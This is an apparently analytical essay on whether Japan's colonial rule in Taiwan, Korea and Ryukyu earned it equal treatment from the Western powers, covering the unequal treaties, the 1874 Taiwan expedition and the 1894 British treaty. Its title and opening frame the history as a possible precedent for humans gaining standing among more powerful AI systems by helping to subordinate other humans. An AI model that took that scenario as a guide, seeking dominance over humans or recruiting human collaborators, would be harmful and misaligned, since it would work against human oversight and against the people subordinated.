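# Japan's colonies in Taiwan and Korea as a route to great-power status, and what the case suggests about humans among AI systems

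## Japan's unequal treaties and what equal treatment meant

From the 1850s, treaties gave Western states rights in Japan that Japan did not have in the West. By 1911 Japan had freed itself from these treaties and formed an alliance with Britain, and other governments counted it among the great powers. In the same years it fought China and Russia, took Taiwan and annexed Korea. This overlap raises the question of whether Japan became an equal of the Western powers because it ruled its neighbours.

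If Japan gained equality by ruling Taiwan and Korea, the case might look like a precedent for humans who hope to gain standing among much more powerful AI systems by helping to subordinate other humans. Whether it is one depends first on whether colonial rule did bring Japan equality. That is hard to settle because "equal" covers several things, which Japan received at different dates and from different governments, and some of which it never fully received.

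### The treaties of the 1850s

Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy brought gunships to Japan in 1853 to make its government open relations, and he got a treaty the next year. Its terms were modest. American ships could take on wood, water, coal and provisions at two ports, Shimoda and Hakodate, and only through Japanese officials (The World and Japan Database, *Treaty of Peace and Amity*). The United States demanded more in the treaty that its consul general, Townsend Harris, signed at Edo (now Tokyo) in July 1858. Americans could now live in a larger number of ports and trade there without going through Japanese officials (The World and Japan Database, *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*). Britain, France, the Netherlands and Russia made similar treaties with Japan.

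Historians call the Harris treaty and similar treaties the "unequal treaties" because of three burdens that Shahabuddin (2019) identifies in *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law*: extraterritoriality, limits on tariff autonomy, and one-sided most-favoured-nation treatment. Parts of the Harris treaty did favour Japan. It prohibited opium imports and let Japan buy warships and hire naval and military men in the United States.

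Extraterritoriality meant that a foreigner in Japan answered to his own consul and not to a Japanese judge. Under Article VI of the Harris treaty, American consular courts tried Americans for offences against Japanese people under American law, while the Japanese authorities tried Japanese people for offences against Americans. The arrangement was unequal because it applied only in Japan, so a Japanese person in San Francisco had no Japanese court to go to.

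The wreck of the British ship *Normanton* made the arrangement notorious. The ship sank on the way from Yokohama to Kobe in October 1886. Her captain, John William Drake, escaped in the lifeboats with his European crew, and all 25 Japanese passengers died. *Normanton incident*, an encyclopedia article, recounts that the British consular court at Kobe cleared the captain and crew, and that the British Court for Japan found Drake guilty only after an uproar in Japan. The judge was British both times. Both sides of the long argument over the fairness of the consular courts can cite this case. Japanese critics claimed that injustice was the general rule in those courts, but a British court did eventually convict a British captain.

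Even the Japanese state had to sue in these courts. In 1892 a British P&O steamer cut the Japanese torpedo boat *Chishima* in two in the Inland Sea, and 74 of the crew drowned. The government sued in the British consular court at Yokohama. *Not Only Territorial Waters but Also Free Sea* traces the three years of legal dispute that followed, partly over whether the Inland Sea was Japanese water or high seas. In an earlier dispute over cholera control, however, some of the imperial powers and their nationals took Japan's side, as Fuess (2014) finds in *Informal Imperialism and the 1879 Hesperia Incident*.

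The second burden was the tariff. The 1858 treaty fixed Japan's duties in an attached schedule, and Britain, France, the United States and the Netherlands obtained a new schedule in a convention of 1866. Its general basis was five per cent of the value of imports and exports, according to the text in the *Directory and Chronicle*. The schedule in *Japan, Tariff under Convention of 1866* set a five per cent duty on clocks, boots and cutlery, so the Japanese government could not protect new clockmakers with a high duty. The convention also applied inside Japan, exempting Japanese goods on their way to an open port from tax and transit duty, according to its text in The World and Japan Database.

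How much money this cost Japan is less clear. A committee's comparison in the papers of the U.S. Department of State put total revenue in one fiscal year at 55.7 million yen, with 41.4 million from land taxes and only 2.2 million from customs, or about 4 per cent (the document prints 2.7, which does not match its own figures). Tripling the duties would have raised about 4.4 million yen more, or 8 per cent of revenue, and less if trade had shrunk in response. The lost revenue mattered but was not ruinous. Losing the power to protect new industries may have mattered more, but these figures do not measure that.

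The third burden, the most-favoured-nation clause, was the least visible. Such a clause promises one country any privileges that another country gets. Article IX of Perry's treaty bound Japan to give Americans any advantage it later gave to anyone else, at once and without consultation. The United States made no such promise to Japan. For example, the treaty let Americans at Shimoda walk up to seven *ri* (Japanese miles) from an island in the harbour. If Japan had later allowed Russians to walk ten, Americans would have gained the same right that day without giving anything in return.

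Because the powers' rights were linked in this way, Japan could not easily get out of the treaties one at a time. In 1878 the United States agreed to annul the 1866 tariff, but Article X of the agreement, printed in the *Directory and Chronicle*, required the other treaty powers to accept similar terms first, and they did not. The Harris treaty also had no end date. From July 1872 either side could, on a year's notice, call for revision by commissioners from both, but Japan had no right to leave the treaty.

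### The standard of civilization

Revising the treaties required Western consent, which Western governments could refuse on the grounds that Japan did not meet the standard of civilization. This was the nineteenth-century test of law, government and conduct that European states used to decide which countries to treat as equals. Nobody had written it down in one place, but roughly, a country passed if Europeans thought they could trust its courts, codes and officials with their persons and property. A country that failed could expect consular courts and fixed tariffs, which European lawyers could regard as proper treatment.

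European international society was the group of states that accepted one another as equals under shared law and diplomacy. Suzuki (2005) calls it "Janus-faced", after the Roman god with two faces, because its members treated one another with law and mutual respect but coerced outsiders in the name of civilization.

Harris supported his demands with the law of nations, but Shahabuddin notes that the Japanese officials he was negotiating with hardly knew what he was referring to. They were already familiar with ranking peoples by culture. The Chinese court had for centuries placed itself at the centre of the world and treated every other ruler as a subordinate. Formal relations between China and Japan had ended in the mid-sixteenth century, when Japan demanded equal status and China refused. Japan also claimed superiority over Korea, which never accepted the claim.

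Shahabuddin argues that Japanese scholars adopted the European standard because it was useful and soon used it to express their own imperial ambitions. This is a history of ideas, and Shahabuddin expressly does not claim that those ideas caused the later empire. But it does suggest that a Japanese statesman could see the standard as a reason to reform the courts at home so that Japan would meet it, or as a reason to rule "uncivilized" people abroad to show that Japan already did.

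### What equal treatment could consist of

Recognition, meaning treatment by other powers as an equal, also takes more than one form. The most basic is counting as a state. For the years before 1920, the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) requires a population above 500,000 and diplomatic missions, of at least the rank of chargé d'affaires, with Britain and France. A country could meet these criteria and still have foreign judges sitting in its ports. Equality requires more than statehood, and the term covers at least five separate things.

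Treaty revision removes legal burdens. In a treaty of July 1894, for example, Britain agreed to give up its consular courts in Japan. An alliance shows regard in a different way, because another government ties some of its own safety to yours. Japan's alliance with Britain lasted from 1902 to 1922, according to CSIS's *Reassuring Presence*. But governments ally with states they need, so an alliance does not prove esteem.

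The great powers sent one another ambassadors, while a lesser state usually received a minister, who headed a legation. The distinction was more than ceremonial, but embassy rank is a poor measure of power. *What Is a Great Power?* recounts that when the political scientists Singer and Small counted the ambassadors each country received, Spain came out as the most important country before the First World War. A seat at conferences matters more, because it brings a say in settlements that concern other people's territory.

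Equal treatment of nationals concerns ordinary Japanese abroad rather than the Japanese state. The 1894 treaty with Britain, in The World and Japan Database, promised each side's subjects the same treatment as natives in commerce and navigation. This protected merchants and their cargo but did not oblige every country to admit Japanese labourers. A government could have the other four kinds of equality while other countries still turned its emigrants away.

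### Dating Japan's arrival

Political scientists' lists of great powers differ on when Japan became one. Singer and Small's list, the standard one in the Correlates of War data, includes Japan from 1895. An appendix entitled *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers* compares it with three others, which start Japan in 1895 (Kenneth Waltz), 1900 (George Modelski) and 1905 (Jack Levy). Although the comparison itself begins in 1895, that year is Japan's actual entry date in Singer and Small's list. *What Is a Great Power?* has Japan entering their list three years before the United States, which enters in 1898. Waltz's date deserves less weight because the appendix extrapolated it from a table with benchmark years such as 1910.

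All of these dates rest on scholars' judgment rather than measurement. Singer and his colleagues acknowledged that they followed the rather intuitive criteria of diplomatic historians. Levy's 1983 list gives 1905, but an article he later co-wrote gives 1895. In *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, Greve and Levy (2017) follow the historian S. C. M. Paine in calling the war of 1894–95 the first time that Europe recognised an Asian state as a great power and sovereign equal. Finn credits both victories, over China in 1895 and over Russia in 1905. The 1895 date cannot show that colonies brought rank, because Japan beat China and took Taiwan in the same spring, and a scholar would choose that year whether the victory or the colony seemed decisive.

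Historians also disagree about when Japanese expansion began. Among those Greve and Levy cite, some date it to the war with China and others to the 1870s, when Japan sent an expedition to Taiwan, aiming to take the aboriginal territories there. The table uses the earlier date.

| Year | Expansion | Recognition, or refusal of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 | Japan sends an expedition to aboriginal Taiwan | – |
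| 1876 | Japan imposes an unequal treaty on Korea | – |
| 1879 | Japan abolishes the Ryukyu kingdom and makes it Okinawa Prefecture | – |
| 1894 | War with China begins in late July | On 16 July Britain signs a treaty to end its consular courts in Japan |
| 1895 | China cedes Taiwan | – |
| 1899 | – | Western consular courts in Japan close |
| 1900–01 | – | Japan fights in China beside seven other powers |
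| 1902 | – | Britain signs an alliance with Japan |
| 1905 | Japan defeats Russia and makes Korea a protectorate | Britain raises its Tokyo legation to an embassy |
| 1910 | Japan annexes Korea | – |
| 1911 | – | New treaties restore Japan's tariff autonomy |
| 1914 | Japan seizes German holdings in Shandong and the Pacific | – |
| 1919 | – | Japan sits among the five leading powers at Paris, which does not adopt its racial-equality clause |
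| 1922 | – | The Washington naval treaty allots Japan three-fifths of the British or American battleship tonnage |
| 1924 | – | The United States bars Japanese immigrants |

### Three ways colonies could have helped

If ruling Taiwan and Korea did help Japan, it could have done so in three distinct ways, and people who agree that "empire made Japan a great power" may have any of them in mind.

Other powers may have taken colonial rule as proof of rank, much as they might take a constitution or a modern court. Some Japanese leaders thought so. In an 1887 memorandum, Foreign Minister Inoue Kaoru told his colleagues that Japan must found "a new, European-style empire on the edge of Asia". *Japanese Imperialism and Colonialism*, from Places, Images, Times & Transformations, quotes the memorandum as evidence of a desire for equality. It is good evidence of what Inoue believed would impress Europe,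 but not that Europe was impressed.

Alternatively, colonies may have made Japan stronger by bringing it money, bases and military power, and the other powers may have respected that strength without caring much where it came from. *Places, Images, Times & Transformations* lists markets, raw materials and strategic needs among Japan's motives for expansion, alongside the wish for equality. But the order of events doesn't fit this explanation well, at least at first. Japan began building up its forces in the 1880s to compete with China's, as *East Asia Before the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95* describes, and those forces destroyed the Chinese army in Korea and won control of the sea before Japan had Taiwan.

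The remaining possibility is that powers bargained over colonies. Two powers each hold or want a territory that the other could dispute, and each agrees to leave the other's alone. Such a bargain could work even if Korea brought Japan no prestige or profit, as long as Japan wanted to act there without interference and another government wanted Japan's consent to something elsewhere.

Later sections test these three possibilities, which should have left different evidence. If colonies were a qualification, foreign governments should have cited Japan's colonial rule when they granted it equal treatment, and the grants should have followed the conquests. If colonies were a source of strength, their revenue and bases should have contributed to the wars and alliances that raised Japan's rank. If there was a bargain, both sides should have made concessions in the same document or the same round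 of talks.

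## The view that colonies qualified Japan for membership

Shogo Suzuki, a scholar of international relations, argues that Japan expanded in the 1870s partly to prove that it was a civilized state. In that decade it sent soldiers to Taiwan, forced a treaty on Korea and abolished the Ryukyu Kingdom. Each act had other motives, but Suzuki thinks Japanese leaders also meant it as a display for European governments, which claimed the right to do such things themselves. If he is right, Japan sought equal treatment partly by ruling others, but that would not show that anyone treated Japan as an equal for that reason.

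### The older account

Suzuki argues against the "English School", a group of scholars who hold that states form a society with shared rules and do not merely compete for power. Hedley Bull and Adam Watson edited the school's history of how this society spread, *The Expansion of International Society* (1984). Gerrit Gong's *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society* (1984) covers the test newcomers had to pass.

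In these books, as Suzuki describes them, Japan joined by modernising its government, learning international law, adopting European diplomatic practice and attending conferences. Bull stressed that non-European states had themselves sought membership for its rights and the protection of its rules. Watson wrote that Europeans and Americans offered instruction in government and arms, and that local elites usually welcomed it.

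Bull acknowledged the role of conquest, pointing out that centuries of trade had failed to bring Asian states into the European society and that they entered it only in the age of imperialism. Suzuki objects that the account of what the newcomers learned then omits the violence. Watson, for example, praised the joint Western interventions in China as "the most impressive overseas achievement of the international Concert". To many Chinese, those interventions meant unequal treaties and the sacking of the Summer Palace in 1860.

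Suzuki traces the omission partly to the school's sources. Following the scholar Edward Keene, he says that the school took its picture of a society of independent states from A. H. L. Heeren, a historian defending the old European order against Napoleon's empire. Heeren wanted to show that European states respected one another's freedom, and he gave no proper account of what they did outside Europe. Suzuki argued in *Japan's socialization into janus-faced European International Society* (2005) that the result is a lopsided story in which joining the society reduces conflict, whereas Japan's entry went together with a war against China.

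### Two sets of rules

Suzuki's own argument starts from the double standard that led him to call this society Janus-faced. European states claimed a right to take over some or all of a local ruler's powers, by force if necessary, to introduce civilization to peoples they called uncivilized.

A civilized state therefore kept to international law and maintained permanent diplomatic relations, as Gong describes, but it was also entitled to "civilize" others. Suzuki points out that even European states too weak to run their own civilizing missions happily signed unequal treaties with Asian countries, because such treaties marked the European signatory as superior.

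Japanese leaders saw both kinds of behaviour first-hand. They dealt mainly with Britain, France, Russia and the United States, all of which had overseas or continental empires by 1898, when the Americans took the Philippines. Suzuki uses the sociological idea of role-taking, which holds that people who depend on someone powerful have good reason to work out how that person sees the world and act accordingly. On this view, a country that wanted admission to the European society would copy how its members treated outsiders as well as one another.

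In "strategic learning", a state adopts some of the group's practices because they are useful, while in "emulative learning" it takes the group's standards as its own. Suzuki argues that China did not fully reach strategic learning. Chinese officials built arsenals and shipyards, but most did not accept that Europeans were more civilized than they were, and China kept receiving tribute (missions that brought gifts from a lesser ruler to acknowledge a greater one). Japan, he argues, went further and reached emulative learning, so its early expansion was partly a performance, with the European powers as the main audience and its Asian neighbours often "props on the stage".

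He does not claim to explain all of Japanese imperialism, nor does he present Japan as merely a victim of European example. But he rejects the view that talk of civilizing others was only a cover for greed. The Meiji leaders, who had governed Japan since 1868, were "creatures of their time", he writes, and could not simply set aside the beliefs of that time.

That last claim is hard to establish, because a sincere believer and a cynic would have written much the same memoranda. Suzuki relies heavily on how officials justified themselves, reasoning that people reveal a norm when they appeal to it, even while breaking it. This method can show which standards Japanese officials expected others to accept, but not that the others were persuaded.

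Japan had also ranked its neighbours long before Europeans arrived. Shahabuddin finds a Japanese version of the Chinese hierarchy, with Japan at its centre, as early as the sixth century. In 1609 the lord of Satsuma, in southern Japan, sent troops to Ryukyu and made its king swear allegiance. Later kings ruled under Satsuma's supervision, although Japan officially left the kingdom independent to avoid a confrontation with China.

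Suzuki's claim is compatible with this history if it is limited to a change in the form that superiority had to take. In the older East Asian order, a ruler gained prestige from having many tributaries who performed the proper rituals, not from ruling colonies directly. Japanese leaders believed that colonies with clear borders did bring prestige in the European order.

### The expedition to Taiwan in 1874

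In 1871 a storm drove 66 Ryukyuans to Taiwan, where indigenous people killed 54 of them. Chinese officials rescued the survivors. The following year a Japanese diplomat found a report of the killings in the official Beijing gazette, and politicians and officers in Japan demanded a punitive expedition. Their demand assumed that the dead were Japanese, which was far from settled because Ryukyu's kings also paid tribute to China.

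Charles LeGendre, an American, supplied the legal argument. As US consul at Amoy (now Xiamen), he had tried to get compensation from China for the murder of Americans on Taiwan, and had argued that China could not claim sovereignty over land whose inhabitants it had failed to civilize. In October 1872 he stopped in Japan on his way to Washington, and the American minister to Japan, Charles DeLong, introduced him to the foreign minister, Soejima Taneomi. DeLong remarked that if nobody on the island obeyed China's orders, it was there for the taking, and Soejima said that Japan would like to have it too.

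The Japanese government hired LeGendre, who drew up detailed plans for colonising Taiwan's east coast. He advised that international law allowed a great power to take over "savage lands" as long as it brought civilization to them. His advice is some of the best evidence for Suzuki's claim that Japan learned the rule from the West, because it can be traced to a particular person and date.

In 1873 Soejima went to Beijing, partly to find out whether China claimed to govern all of Taiwan. He made a display of the journey, sailing in Western-style gunboats with an all-Japanese crew, choosing Western-style lodgings at Tianjin and refusing to kowtow to the emperor. He argued that, as an ambassador, he outranked the Western diplomats in Beijing, and the Chinese court eventually received him ahead of them.

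While the court was busy with this quarrel, Soejima's subordinate Yanagiwara Sakimitsu asked Chinese officials what they intended to do about the killings. They said that China ruled some of the island's indigenous people but could not control the others. They did not consent to an expedition, but Soejima reported to Tokyo that matters had gone smoothly.

He soon lost office in a dispute over Korea, but his successors kept to the plan. Japanese troops landed in May 1874 and captured and executed an indigenous chief, whose people surrendered by July. China then paid an indemnity and signed an agreement that described the murdered Ryukyuans as Japanese citizens.

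Suzuki draws on the historian Robert Eskildsen, who studied how Japanese newspapers and woodblock prints portrayed the campaign. Artists often gave the soldiers Western clothes and hairstyles, and sometimes samurai emblems. They frequently drew the indigenous people as cannibals, though there was little evidence of cannibalism. Eskildsen argues that this exaggeration made the Japanese seem further from the "savages" and removed a middle ground in which Westerners might have placed Japan alongside its neighbours. He sees colonial ventures as part of how Japan modernised, not merely a result of modernisation.

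Eskildsen acknowledges that the publishers left no explanation of why they exaggerated. They were also selling to Japanese customers, so their prints are better evidence of how Japanese people were learning to see themselves than of any attempt to impress the British or French.

Other historians explain the expedition by domestic politics. Marlene Mayo calls it a "safety valve" for discontented samurai, the old warrior class, whose stipends the government was trying to cut. The leadership had just split over whether to send troops to Korea, one of its members had survived an assassination attempt in January 1874, and a samurai rebellion broke out in February. Suzuki answers that colonial plans existed as early as 1872, and that a need to distract the samurai does not explain why Japanese leaders wanted a colony. Both explanations may hold, because unrest could explain the timing and the earlier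 plans could explain the choice of target.

The government hid the colonial part of its plan, which is harder to reconcile with the idea of a display. LeGendre advised it to present punishment as the "ostensible object" and to keep quiet about annexation, to avoid provoking foreign opposition. In April 1874 the foreign minister instructed the consul in Shanghai to contradict any rumour that departed from the official explanation. It is odd that Japanese leaders concealed their wish for a colony if they thought that acquiring one would by itself raise their country's rank. Suzuki's view fits better if they intended to display the lawful punishment of "savages", with a colony to follow once the claim was secure.

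Foreigners in the treaty ports soon learned of the secret colonial plan, and the Western response was unfavorable. Sir Harry Parkes, the British minister in Japan, thought the Japanese were "making a false step" and spending money "to gratify national conceit". Western diplomats feared that a war with China would damage trade, and they demanded that their own countries' ships and advisers take no part.

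### The Ganghwa treaty of 1876

Japan's first unequal treaty as the stronger party was with Korea. The new Japanese government had written to the Korean court in 1868 to announce that the emperor had assumed power. Korean officials refused the letter, partly because it referred to the Japanese emperor with a character they reserved for China's emperor. Years of argument over protocol followed.

In September 1875 the Japanese warship *Un'yo* entered the waters near Ganghwa Island, regarded as the gateway to Seoul. Her official task was to survey, but Suzuki thinks the government almost certainly meant to provoke an incident. Korean forces fired on her. The following January, the envoys Kuroda Kiyotaka and Inoue Kaoru arrived with warships to demand a treaty, and a Japanese newspaper pointed out the resemblance to Perry's visit.

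The Korean negotiators asked what a treaty was. Kuroda said it meant opening ports and trading. They replied that Korea and Japan had traded for 300 years without one, and he told them that no country now traded without a treaty.

Article 1 of the treaty, signed in February 1876, declared Korea an independent state with the same rights as Japan. Its purpose was to deny that Korea was subordinate to China. Article 10 gave Japan extraterritoriality in Korea, much as Western states had it in Japan. The Koreans may not have minded, because Japanese officials had traditionally tried Japanese people in Korea. Under European law, however, the arrangement marked Korea as the inferior party.

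In one round of talks, Mori Arinori, Japan's envoy in Beijing, treated Korea as independent of China but denied that international law protected its waters. Chinese officials told him that the *Un'yo*, a Japanese warship, had been inside Korea's territorial waters, and they cited the Chinese translation of *Elements of International Law*, a textbook by the American jurist Henry Wheaton. Mori answered that Korea had signed no treaties and so was outside international law. Yet he also insisted that Korea was an independent state, with which Japan could deal without asking China.

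Mori's argument shows how well Japanese diplomats had learned the double standard, but not whether he believed in it or merely found it convenient. Japan's first approach to Korea may also have had little to do with European influence. The historian Key-Hiuk Kim traces it to samurai loyalists who believed Korea had been Japan's tributary in ancient times and wanted to restore that relationship. Suzuki accepts that the change from this older thinking to a European model was gradual.

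Kim remarks that Japan was "making little headway" in revising its own unequal treaties with Western powers when it imposed one on Korea. Westerners kept their privileges in Japan even after Japan gained the same privileges in Korea.

### The abolition of the Ryukyu Kingdom

The Ryukyu Kingdom had long paid tribute to both China and Japan, and in 1854 it had signed its own treaty with the United States. Such a country did not fit well into European law, under which a territory was supposed to have one sovereign and clear borders, and other states could claim land that nobody effectively governed.

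Japan removed the ambiguity in stages. In 1872 it named the king, Sho Tai, lord of a "Ryukyu fief" and took over his foreign relations. In 1875 Matsuda Michiyuki, a Home Ministry official, ordered him to stop sending tribute to China, stop seeking Chinese confirmation of his title and close his trading mission in Fuzhou. Matsuda justified these orders by citing international law.

Suzuki infers that Matsuda used legal language partly to show European governments that Japan accepted their rules. The king did not regard international law as binding, and Japan could have forced him to obey without mentioning it.

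But Japan also had a more practical reason to use the law, to defend its hold on Ryukyu against rival claims. In a dispute over the Bonin Islands, south of Tokyo, the British minister, Parkes, had told Japanese officials that a state had no title to nearby territory unless it governed it. If distance did decide the matter, he added, Ryukyu might belong to China. After hearing this, the Japanese government had reason to put its authority over Ryukyu into legal form, whether or not it cared about prestige. Suzuki accepts this defensive motive and adds the wish for status as a second one, but the orders of 1875 would probably read the same whether or not Japan had that wish.

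The Ryukyuans also tried to use their treaties, appealing to the American, French and Dutch legations in Tokyo. When the Japanese government found out, it hurried to complete the annexation. China protested as well. The Japanese foreign minister, Terashima Munenori, replied that China's confirmation of a Ryukyuan king was mere ceremony, like a pope's recognition of a European one. In March 1879 Matsuda arrived with orders to abolish the kingdom, backed by the threat of force. The king left his palace, and on 4 April the islands became Okinawa Prefecture.

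Of the three cases, Ryukyu least supports the view that colonies qualified Japan for membership. Gustave Boissonade, a French legal adviser to the Japanese government, had recommended leaving the kingdom's institutions in place and controlling only its diplomacy. The historian Oguma Eiji compares this advice to European indirect rule in the colonies. Japan instead made the islands a prefecture, formally part of Japan, which suggests that it cared more about an undisputed border than about having a colony to show.

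### What Japanese contemporaries said

Fukuzawa Yukichi, one of the leading liberal writers of the period, set out the hierarchy of peoples in his *Outline of a Theory of Civilization* (1875). He put Europe and the United States at the top, called Turkey, China and Japan half-civilized, and placed Africa and Australia last as savage. He wrote that the ranking was widely accepted because it rested on undeniable fact. Japan's middle position matters for Suzuki's argument because someone who accepts such a scale and finds his own country halfway up has a motive to raise its rank, and one way to do so is to point to peoples ranked below it.

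Ten years later *Jiji Shinpo*, the newspaper Fukuzawa had founded, published an editorial usually known as "Leaving Asia". It called for Japan to leave the ranks of Asia and to deal with China and Korea just as Western nations did. A few months earlier, Chinese troops had defeated a coup attempt in Seoul by Korean reformers whom Fukuzawa had encouraged, and the editorial reads in part as a disappointed supporter's reaction.

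Suzuki quotes the editorial as Fukuzawa's own work, but the newspaper printed it unsigned, and scholars have disputed how many of the paper's unsigned editorials he wrote. They also disagree about its importance, since it drew little attention until historians took it up after the Second World War. Even if he wrote all of it, it cannot have had much effect on policy if few people discussed it at the time. Suzuki also notes that Fukuzawa was inconsistent about using force to spread civilization.

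A memorandum of 1884 is better evidence about the government. Hanabusa Yoshimoto, then minister to Russia and previously minister to Korea, asked the foreign minister whether "the most civilised Asians should join the Europeans in developing barbarous lands". This is close to the choice that Suzuki describes. But Hanabusa's immediate concern was to occupy Taiwan before France did, as France was then at war with China. He gave reasons of both status and security for the same proposal.

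Inoue Kaoru, the foreign minister who received it, wrote the 1887 memorandum on a European-style empire. The memorandum may not have been a plan for colonies, though writers often quote it as one. Japan called itself an empire long before it ruled Taiwan, and Inoue was urging his colleagues to make their own country and people like those of Europe. He was then trying to revise the unequal treaties and was known for promoting Western ways at home. On this reading, he was arguing for domestic reform at least as much as for conquest.

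By 1894 talk of civilization had become common in Japan. Mutsu Munemitsu, the foreign minister during the war with China, was defending his own policy when he described the war in his memoirs as a collision between the new civilization of the West and the old one of East Asia. A Japanese picture from 1894 shows a soldier in Western uniform carrying a child who represents Korea and shooting a Chinese opium smoker, with the word "civilisation" coming out of the gun.

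Okakura Tenshin, a writer on art, scorned this view. In *The Book of Tea* (1906), written in English for Western readers, he remarked that Westerners had thought Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and began to call it civilized when it killed thousands of people on the battlefields of Manchuria, where it had just fought Russia. He wrote that if civilization depended on glory in war, he would rather Japan stayed barbarous.

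Suzuki opens his chapter on Japan's expansion with this remark. It is more useful than statements of what Japan hoped Westerners would admire, because it is a Japanese observer's judgment of what they did admire. But Okakura was writing about victory in battle and did not mention the government of Taiwan or Korea. If he was right, Japan gained respect by beating a European army, which it could have done without governing colonies well or even having any.

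### Advertising colonial rule after 1895

Once Japan had colonies, its officials and their supporters described them to foreigners in some detail. Takekoshi Yosaburo, a member of the Japanese parliament, plainly presented colonies as a qualification for great-power status in his book on Taiwan, which appeared in English in 1907 as *Japanese Rule in Formosa* (Formosa was the usual Western name for the island). He wrote that Western nations had long thought the work of colonising and civilising was theirs alone, and that Japan now wished to share in it.

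The Japanese administration in Korea began issuing annual reports in English on "reforms and progress", starting with one for 1907. The reports, plainly not intended for Korean readers, gave foreign diplomats, missionaries and journalists the administration's own account of courts, schools, railways and public health.

The largest effort was the Japan–British Exhibition, which ran at the White City in London from May to October 1910 and drew some eight million visitors. Alongside gardens and works of art, the organisers put on displays from Taiwan, Korea and Manchuria, and had indigenous people from Taiwan live in a model village on the site. European exhibitions had put colonised people on show in the same way for decades. Japan annexed Korea in August, while the exhibition was open.

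Western writers disagreed about Japanese rule in Korea. George Trumbull Ladd, an American philosopher at Yale, praised Japanese policy in *In Korea with Marquis Ito* (1908). He was not an independent witness, since he had gone to Korea as a guest of Ito Hirobumi, who headed the Japanese administration there. In the same year the journalist Frederick McKenzie published *The Tragedy of Korea*, which described villages that Japanese troops had burned while suppressing Korean resistance. Some readers clearly judged Japan by how it ruled, and McKenzie's example suggests that such judgments could lower respect for Japan as well as raise it.

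The British alliance and the British embassy both came before any of these books, reports and exhibits appeared, so the publicity cannot explain either. A favourable reputation for colonial government might have eased later dealings, such as the tariff treaties of 1911. Western diplomats had other ways of learning about Taiwan after 1895, but showing that colonial rule influenced the earlier decisions would require evidence that diplomats discussed it at the time.

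### Whether Western governments rewarded the display

Suzuki writes that only an actor's peers can confer prestige, but most of his evidence comes from the Japanese side rather than from the Western powers. He shows Japanese officials learning European rules, applying them to their neighbours and expecting to gain by it. None of the Western officials in his three cases gives Japan's treatment of its neighbours as a reason for treating Japan as an equal. Parkes disapproved of the Taiwan expedition. DeLong and LeGendre encouraged it, but DeLong conveyed no offer of better treaty terms, and LeGendre soon worked for the Japanese government.

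Suzuki's study of Japan's expansion is also limited by its period. It mainly covers the 1870s to the outbreak of war in 1894, before Japan had any overseas colony. It can therefore explain why Japanese leaders might have wanted Taiwan in 1895, but it wasn't designed to explain how having Taiwan affected Japan's position in 1902, or how having Korea affected it in 1911.

The timing of concessions in those years does not fit the view that the display worked. Japan did most of its "civilizing" of neighbours between 1874 and 1879, but in that time it obtained only the conditional American tariff agreement of 1878, which never took effect. After the failed coup of 1884, Japan was cautious in Korea for nearly a decade, largely because it feared China's growing forces. Britain agreed to give up its consular courts at the end of that period, nine days before fighting with China began.

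If reputations build slowly, Britain in 1894 may have been responding to twenty years of Japanese conduct, including the treatment of Korea and Taiwan. But Japan also rewrote its laws and built a modern army and navy in those years, and this defence of the view gives no way to separate the effect of expansion from the effects of those reforms.

The view is also ambiguous about what colonies qualified a country for. Suzuki mostly speaks of membership in European international society, but also calls colonial possessions a hallmark of great-power status. Colonies were not a condition of membership, since Sweden and Switzerland were secure members with virtually no colonies. They may have been a mark of great powers, but Portugal and the Netherlands ruled large empires and neither ranked as a great power in 1900. At most, then, colonies strengthened a claim to high rank that a country had to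 establish in some other way.

The three cases do show that expansion counted little against Japan. DeLong told Soejima that the United States did not take other peoples' lands but was quite happy to see friendly states do so. Parkes objected to the expense of the Taiwan expedition and the risk of war with China, but he did not argue that Japan had no right to rule the people who lived there. The European powers of the time did not make Japan choose between ruling its neighbours and being accepted as an equal, as a society of states that punished conquest would have done.

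## The view that legal reform won equality first

Britain agreed on 16 July 1894 to give up its courts in Japan. Fighting with China began on 25 July, and Japan did not acquire Taiwan until the following spring. Britain cannot have been rewarding Japan for its colonial rule, because Japan had no overseas colonies yet. The rival explanation is that Japan earned the concession with new laws and courts, and by bargaining for more than twenty years with governments whose merchants wanted better access to the country.

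### What the treaty gave and what it delayed

Aoki Shuzo, Japan's minister in London, and Lord Kimberley, the British foreign secretary, signed the *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* (full text in "The World and Japan" Database). Article XX replaced the British treaties of the 1850s and 1860s and ended British courts' jurisdiction in Japan. Japanese courts would try British subjects from the day the new treaty took effect. The most-favoured-nation clause, which had bound only Japan, now bound both countries.

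In return, the new treaty let British subjects live, travel and trade anywhere in Japan, although they could lease land but not own it. The old treaties had kept most foreigners in the open ports, and foreigners had needed passports to travel inland.

The treaty could not take effect for at least five years, and Japan had to give a year's notice first. In a separate note, Japan promised to have its new legal codes working before it gave that notice. The Civil Code took full effect on 16 July 1898. The treaty came into force on 17 July 1899, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan*.

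These dates complicate the claim that legal reform came first. Japan had a Western-style penal code from 1882 and a constitution from 1889, but in 1892 its parliament, the Diet, postponed the first version of the Civil Code, so Britain signed before Japan had a civil code in force. Britain relied partly on the reforms Japan had made and partly on a promise to finish them, with the five-year delay as security.

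Foreigners also kept some privileges after 1899. The foreign settlements in the ports became part of the surrounding Japanese towns, but Article XVIII preserved the perpetual leases there on their existing terms. Britain, France and Germany argued that those terms exempted both the land and the houses on it from Japanese taxes. An arbitration tribunal at The Hague agreed in May 1905, the same month Japan destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima.

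### Why tariff autonomy came only in 1911

A protocol signed on the same day as the treaty fixed Japanese duties of 5 to 15 per cent on a list of goods, many of them important British exports. The duty was 8 per cent on cotton yarn, 10 on cotton cloth and 5 on rails. Japan could apply its own tariff to goods not on the list, subject to its promises to other countries. Britain accepted no such list for its own duties on Japanese goods, so the treaty was still unequal on tariffs.

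But the list would last only as long as the treaty. Unlike the treaties of 1858, this one had a fixed term of twelve years, and after eleven years either side could give twelve months' notice to end it. Japan gave notice on 17 July 1910, exactly eleven years after the treaty took effect.

Japan annexed Korea the next month, but the timetable for tariff autonomy in 1911 came from a clause that Aoki and Kimberley had signed in 1894, not from the annexation.

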